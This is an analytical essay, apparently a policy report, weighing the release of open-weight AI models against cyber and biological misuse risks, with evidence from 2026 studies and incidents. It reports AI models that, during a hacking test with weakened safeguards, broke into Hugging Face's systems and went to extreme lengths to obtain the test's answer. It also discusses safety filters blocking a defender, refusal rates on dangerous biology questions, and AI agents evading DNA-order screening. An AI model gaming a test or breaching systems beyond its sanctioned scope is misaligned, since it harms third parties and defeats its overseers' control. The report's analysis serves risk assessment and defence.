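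Running such a model also turned out to be easier than some people had expected. In April Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that a model like Mythos Preview would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager". He made a rough guess that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need around 100 advanced chips, at about $10,000 a day. GLM-5.3 has one twenty-fifth as many parameters (320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Lambert was right that an attacker needs good software around the model as well as its weights, but ordinary criminals can afford $1,000 for an attack on Firefox.

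### What open weights gave Hugging Face

Supporters of open release cite the July break-in at Hugging Face as a case where the same openness helped a defender. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder uploaded a dataset designed to exploit two weaknesses in how the company's servers processed datasets. The intruder then stole login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

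Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the breach, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for a hacking test, and that the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to get the test's solution, which they found in Hugging Face's database.

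Hugging Face's monitoring, which used AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Its staff then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

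The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, running it on Hugging Face's own computers. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 a month earlier. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. Security researchers had feared that it would make attacks cheaper, as Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

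*When guardrails go wrong* stresses that an open model without excessive guardrails helped the defence. Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

One case is enough to show that safety filters sometimes block a legitimate defender in an emergency and that an open-weight model can solve the problem, but not how often this happens or whether open weights prevent more harm than they cause. Vetted access might also have worked. Since May, Anthropic had let approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards, but Hugging Face would have had to apply before the attack and send the log to an outside company.

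Hugging Face needed a model that could read a long log and work out what had happened, and GLM-5.2 was good enough. Hugging Face didn't need GLM-5.3's greater skill at writing exploits, so the case supports keeping June's models available more strongly than it supports publishing each more dangerous successor.

Restricting access to weights would not have prevented the break-in, since the attacking models were closed models held by their developer. Better containment at OpenAI or stricter permissions at Hugging Face might have prevented it. The models moved from one compromised Hugging Face server to several internal systems, which is the kind of movement that zero trust is meant to stop. Afterwards, Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the controls on what could run on its systems.

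### Signs of attacks since the release

Better tools for attackers don't necessarily lead to more successful attacks. On 6 October, six weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

It counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a complete log of a very unusual attack and still couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. It found out because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal wouldn't do. Six weeks is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice and investigate attacks.

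By the end of the month Lambert was less confident. People had started talking about "Black October" after a series of critical flaws became public, including one nicknamed PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, which many companies use to store their code. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance suffered a major security incident as he was writing, but he gave it limited weight because thefts have always been common in that industry.

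Black October is hard to interpret because a disclosed flaw isn't an attack. Defenders using the new models to clean up old code would produce a wave of disclosures, and Lambert read reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. But each disclosure also gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before users update. More disclosures could therefore mean that software is getting safer even though its users are temporarily in greater danger.

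Better evidence would come from checking whether attackers exploit newly patched flaws more often after a capable open-weight model is released than they did before. Investigators can usually tell which flaw an intruder used, even when they can't tell which model. If GLM-5.3 matters as much as Anthropic fears, such attacks should have become noticeably faster and more common since August, especially against organizations that are slow to update.

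### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders who fix flaws one at a time can never be sure how many remain, but they can build software in which some kinds of flaw can't occur. A stronger model doesn't help an attacker find a flaw that isn't there, so this resilience lasts through new model releases, while the protection from patching a single bug may not.

Memory errors are the most familiar example. Suppose a program written in C, which is still a very common language, sets aside 64 bytes for a patient's name and an attacker sends 80. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra 16 bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory. If that includes the address of the next instruction, the attacker can choose what the program runs. A memory-safe language such as Rust checks the length automatically and stops the program or reports an error, so the attacker can't use the programmer's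 mistake to take control.

Rewriting old programs in a memory-safe language takes a lot of work and can introduce new bugs. Programmers can also switch off some of the language's checks, and other kinds of mistake remain possible. For example, a program can fail to properly check the certificate that shows a website is genuine, and so accept a forged one without any memory error. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that let an attacker forge these certificates. A customer could have visited a fake copy of a bank's site without any warning.

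Formal verification can rule out a wider range of mistakes. It means proving mathematically that a program always has some property. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs. Testing a billion per second would take about 585 years, but a proof covers them all. In a machine-checked proof, a separate program verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. The developer can publish both the code and the proof, and an attacker who studies them still can't violate the property under the conditions the proof covers.

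Such proofs have taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could reduce the work, because a model can attempt the proof and the checking program will reject any step that doesn't follow. With a large enough reduction, developers could prove the important properties again each time they change a program.

A proof can also cover much less than the phrase "verified library" might suggest. Suppose an engineer proves that a few test programs built from a library of shared code can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover longer inputs, other programs that use the library, or other kinds of flaw. If the test programs do one thing at a time, it also doesn't cover errors that arise when real software does several things at once.

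Someone also has to choose the right property to prove. A payment program could be proven never to corrupt its memory and still let a customer approve a transfer from someone else's account. To rule that out, an engineer has to write down exactly who may approve which payments, and the proof won't catch a mistake in that description. Proofs about code also don't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

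These methods are still the best reason to think that defenders could eventually gain more from AI than attackers do. But they mostly protect new or actively maintained software, and users have to install the verified version, just as they would a patch.

### Equipment that nobody can update

A hospital scanner may run for years on an operating system that its maker no longer supports. A water company may depend on a controller that it can't switch off for long enough to update, or one whose manufacturer has gone out of business. AI can find flaws in this equipment as easily as in any other, but some of those flaws will never be fixed.

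Owners can still limit who can reach the machine. Suppose a scanner only needs to send images to one archive. The hospital can put a small, modern computer between the scanner and the rest of the network that lets through only images going to the archive. A thief who steals a receptionist's password can no longer connect to the scanner, no matter how many flaws the scanner has. The hospital can keep the small computer up to date, even though it can't update the scanner. A visiting technician with an infected laptop could still get around the barrier, so the hospital also needs a way to notice unusual behaviour and to keep treating patients if the scanner fails.

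Anthropic's Glasswing update recommends similar basic measures for all networks, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs. It notes that these measures work "without depending on any single patch landing in time". The advice is old, but many organizations haven't followed it, often because they lack money or staff.

Open-weight models only partly solve that problem. Baptista and Chen report Z.AI's argument that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not only to customers of a few closed-model companies. A small team that maintains its own code could benefit a lot. But a rural hospital with no programmers can't repair its scanner's software, however good a model it downloads. It has to isolate the scanner or buy a new one. Hospitals often plan such purchases years ahead, while AISI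 measured a lag of only 4 to 7 months before attackers can download models as capable as the best closed ones were.

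## Biological misuse, where defences are slow to deploy

Nobody can isolate a whole population from a new virus the way a hospital can isolate a vulnerable scanner. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Dario Amodei worried that capable models might quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, resilience is a much worse substitute for access restriction in biology than in software.

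### What the asymmetry claim requires

Amodei's worry is a reason to withhold a particular model's weights only if all of the following are true:

1. The model enables people to make a dangerous virus who couldn't have done so otherwise. It has to help them with laboratory work as well as with facts.
2. Those people can get the materials. Companies that sell DNA and equipment must fail to notice them, or not look.
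3. The virus spreads between people and makes many of them seriously ill. A virus that grows in a dish may do neither.
4. Defences arrive too late. They must be slow to deploy, and governments must have failed to deploy them in advance.
5. The release makes the difference. The attacker must be unable to get the same help from a closed model, an older open-weight model or a textbook.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. The argument would then probably be wrong, but a 3% chance of helping to cause a pandemic is still large.

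### Why the two fields disclose flaws differently

Security researchers publish software flaws partly because vendors often ignored private reports, according to Schneier on Security's *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research* (2012). In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, explains why the same habit would be dangerous there. Publishing a software flaw lets the vendor fix it and other programmers avoid repeating it, and users usually have affordable ways to protect themselves. But there is no vendor to issue fixes for human bodies, and a fix for one disease can take years. A fix for all diseases may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime could be extremely expensive.

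Kaufman thinks biology is in a similar position to an imagined world that depends on computers but never developed computer security. In that world, cars drive themselves and robots perform surgery using old software that nobody remembers how to repair. The few people who could attack it are busy with other things. Publishing attack methods would cause a disaster long before anyone could rebuild the software. He adds that many biologists share information even more openly than security researchers do, because their norms date from when the main threats were natural and publishing research didn't make them worse.

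AI is also straining the norms for disclosing software flaws. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), Kaufman describes a Linux flaw that a second researcher reported independently nine hours after the first. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days makes little sense if others will find it the same day, so he favours much shorter periods of secrecy, which AI makes practical by helping defenders write fixes faster. Shorter secrecy isn't an option for a biological vulnerability in humans that takes years to fix.

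### What models know and what they refuse

Models already answer questions about laboratory biology better than most specialists. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including its own Beam, on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, while a score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert. Closed models are at least as good. SecureBio, which wrote the test, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its knowledge tests.

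Open-weight models also answer dangerous questions more readily. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. SaferAI also put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology, so its lag in biology may be about as short as it is in hacking.

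The two groups used different questions, which may explain why one saw some refusals and the other saw none. CAISI scored whether GLM-5.2 answered and how much detail it gave, but did not score whether its answers were correct, so the biology results don't show whether the advice would work.

Refusal rates vary widely across the industry. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models. The most cautious refused almost every dangerous request, and the least cautious refused under 10%. No open-weight model came close to the highest refusal rate. On the same benchmark, Reflection AI found that Beam, an open-weight model, refused 65% of the high-risk requests and answered 97% of the harmless ones. Ten of the other open-weight models refused 36% or less of the high-risk requests. Developers of open-weight models could therefore stop much more casual misuse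 without making their models useless to biologists.

The developer of a closed model can also notice suspicious work. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that raised weapons concerns. Anthropic blocked the scientists, although no law required it to, and disclosed the cases in September.

### What happens when people use the models

Tests of a model's knowledge don't show whether a person can use its answers. Researchers measure that as uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it.

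The best evidence comes from a trial that the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The participants worked alone with a harmless virus, on tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

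Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. For example, 69% of those with access succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, although that difference could be due to chance. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

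Models help much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with models. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models, and the study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On one virology test that required long written answers, the models made no clear difference.

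In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little relevant coursework to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a language model and others had only a search engine, and experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks.

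Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, half of them using Beam and half using Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't show this. Every participant worked with a model, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift. The company also doesn't report removing Beam's refusals before the trial, as an attacker could. And if one novice in ten really could make substantial progress with Kimi K3, the average wouldn't be very reassuring. The trial better supports the narrower claim that Beam probably helped these participants no more than a model they could already download.

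### Whether laboratory skill is still the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the physical work. A person has to keep cells alive, avoid contamination and recognize when something has gone wrong, and much of this is tacit knowledge learned through practice. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The participants also had advantages an attacker would lack, including a stocked laboratory and a list of separate tasks. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials, connect the steps, and produce something that spreads.

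Some historical evidence supports sceptics. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it apparently made no one ill. If a group like that failed, a lone novice with a chatbot seems unlikely to do better.

The biosecurity researchers Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) dispute this account of the trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Participants struggled most with a task in which the models had to recommend the right materials, and the 2025 models often recommended the wrong ones. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. So some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a lack of good instructions, an obstacle that shrinks as models improve.

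The trial could also have missed a substantial effect, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Five people with almost no training had completed the core sequence without AI after eight weeks. The tasks were simpler than a real project, but their success suggests that inexperience is a weaker barrier than sceptics assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy.

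People with some university biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that they may gain more from AI because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers, while specialists already have the basic skills and are more likely to gain speed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now carry out some biological design work, and that companies may eventually automate laboratory work too. The studies of novices described here can't show how much a trained biologist with bad intentions would gain.

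On balance, the evidence doesn't show that the models available in 2025 enabled novices to make dangerous viruses, so the first of Amodei's premises remains unproven. But the evidence offers much less reassurance about what a trained person could do with a model from late 2026. Researchers also take about as long to run and publish a large trial as developers take to replace the models it tested.

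### Defences that could be ready beforehand

The fourth premise depends on what society does before an attack. The table summarizes five defences, with rough costs.

| Defence | What it stops | Deployment by 2026 | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Customers who need a company to make dangerous DNA | Many large companies screen voluntarily, but not every seller does | Some software is free; staff have to check suspicious orders |
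| Wastewater monitoring | Nothing directly, but it reveals outbreaks sooner | Fairly common for known diseases, rare for unfamiliar ones | On the order of $100 million a year for a large country |
| Cleaner indoor air | Some of the spread of any airborne disease | Mostly hospitals and laboratories | A few hundred dollars for a room filter; decades to refit most buildings |
| Stockpiled protective equipment | Infection of many of the people who wear it | Many governments hold masks, but they expire | Roughly $20 to $40 for a reusable respirator |
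| Faster vaccines | Severe illness and some spread | Eleven months for the first covid-19 vaccines; 100 days is a target | Billions of dollars, and longer to reach everyone |

Screening is the only one of these defences that can stop an attack before it starts. The seller compares the DNA in each order with that of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening restricts access to materials instead of models, so even a resilience strategy depends partly on restricting access. Gounder wrote in September that American screening still had gaps. Closing them would cost less than the other defences, and a government could require every seller to screen using existing technology.

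But screening software will need to keep improving. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outscored the median expert on a computer-based test of evading it. In Reflection AI's version of the test, the best open-weight model scored 46%. That version involved no real orders, so the score doesn't show how often a company would be fooled.

Screening also does little against a government with its own laboratories. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis that proposes nine layers of defence for this reason. The analysis argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that states mostly have to be deterred.

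Wastewater monitoring gives more time to deploy the other defences. People shed many viruses before they see a doctor, so a laboratory that tests sewage may find an outbreak before hospitals do. Most programmes look for particular diseases, though, and would miss a virus that nobody had thought to test for. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar virus, but it costs more, and an uncommon virus makes up only a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage.

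Unlike vaccines, clean air and masks work before anyone has identified the virus. Suppose a classroom's ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, and the school adds a filter that provides as much clean air as four more replacements an hour. Virus from an infected pupil then builds up to about a third of its previous level. A pupil who would have had a 20% chance of catching the disease from the shared air now has about a 7% chance. An attacker who knows exactly how the filter works would still have trouble designing around it, so it comes close to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle.

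Protective equipment is quick to hand out but slow to make in an emergency. In early 2020, the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators (tight-fitting masks), while officials expected a severe pandemic to require 3.5 billion masks in a year. Governments bought many more during the Covid-19 pandemic, but disposable respirators typically expire after about five years, so much of that supply is now too old. Reusable respirators last longer, and supplying them to 20 million essential workers at $30 each would cost $600 million, far less than another pandemic would.

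Amodei bases his claim that defence takes years on vaccines. His example, the American covid-19 vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed, only partly supports it. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. Distribution took longer, and at the end of 2021 only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. "Multi-year" is therefore accurate for protecting the world, though the first doctors and nurses were protected sooner.

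AI may not speed up vaccine deployment as much as people hope. Moderna designed its covid-19 vaccine within days, and most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing. In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But in August 2025 the American health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that developers produced fastest in 2020.

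These defences work better together. Suppose officials discover an outbreak at 100 cases, the number of cases doubles every week, and a vaccine takes 100 days. There would be about 2 million cases by the time the vaccine was ready. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling to every two weeks, there would be about 14,000. Real outbreaks don't grow so regularly, but each defence gives the next more time to work. Amodei's fourth premise is true today mainly because governments haven't built the defences that work on any virus, even though such defences are possible.

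### What follows for release

A failed defence does more harm in biology than in most cyberattacks. A company hit by ransomware can often restore its files from a backup, and other companies can learn from the attack. Deaths from a pandemic can't be reversed, defenders might get no warning before it starts, and the developer can't take back the model that helped cause it.

This gives unlikely outcomes much more weight. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that releasing a model would add nothing to the risk of a pandemic, but sees a 10% chance that it would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 each year. The average added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. If the pandemic killed 10 million people, fewer than covid-19 did, the release would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, though it would most likely cause none.

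Suppose that a new defence has a 50% chance of working and would prevent 90% of the deaths if it did. The average number of deaths falls only from 1,000 to 550, because the cases in which the defence fails still account for most of them. An uncertain defence is worth having but a poor reason to accept a new danger. Software patches are uncertain too, but defenders get many chances to improve them, and a single failure rarely kills millions.

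These numbers are invented, and smaller ones would favour release. The developer should also count the lives that a model could save, for example by speeding up drug research. But scientists could get much of that benefit through a hosted service with vetted users, so the developer should compare the added risk of publishing the weights with the added benefit of downloading them. A laboratory in a country that American companies won't serve might gain a lot from a download, while many others would gain little.

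The danger also has to come from the new model. Reflection AI defended Beam's release by arguing that comparable models were already available, and withholding Beam would have done little to stop someone who could download Kimi K3. But all 13 models in Reflection AI's pathogen test had already beaten the expert reference, so the baseline for comparison was already high. OpenAI's researchers warned about this gradual build-up of risk when they tested gpt-oss.

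A short delay also achieves less in biology. Four to seven months is long enough to repair many programs, but not to refit buildings or vaccinate the world against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Governments need to start on these defences before a dangerous model appears. Until they do, restrictions on dangerous biological abilities would have to last longer than those on hacking abilities. They can also be narrower, because developers can filter hazardous biology out of the training data.

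Before publishing the weights of a model that may help with biological weapons, a developer should have people with some biological training test it with its refusals removed. The developer should compare their results with those of similar people using the internet alone and using older open-weight models. If the model clearly helps, only defences that are already in place should count in favour of release. Stockpiled respirators would count, but a plan to make vaccines in 100 days would count for little until someone had shown that it works.
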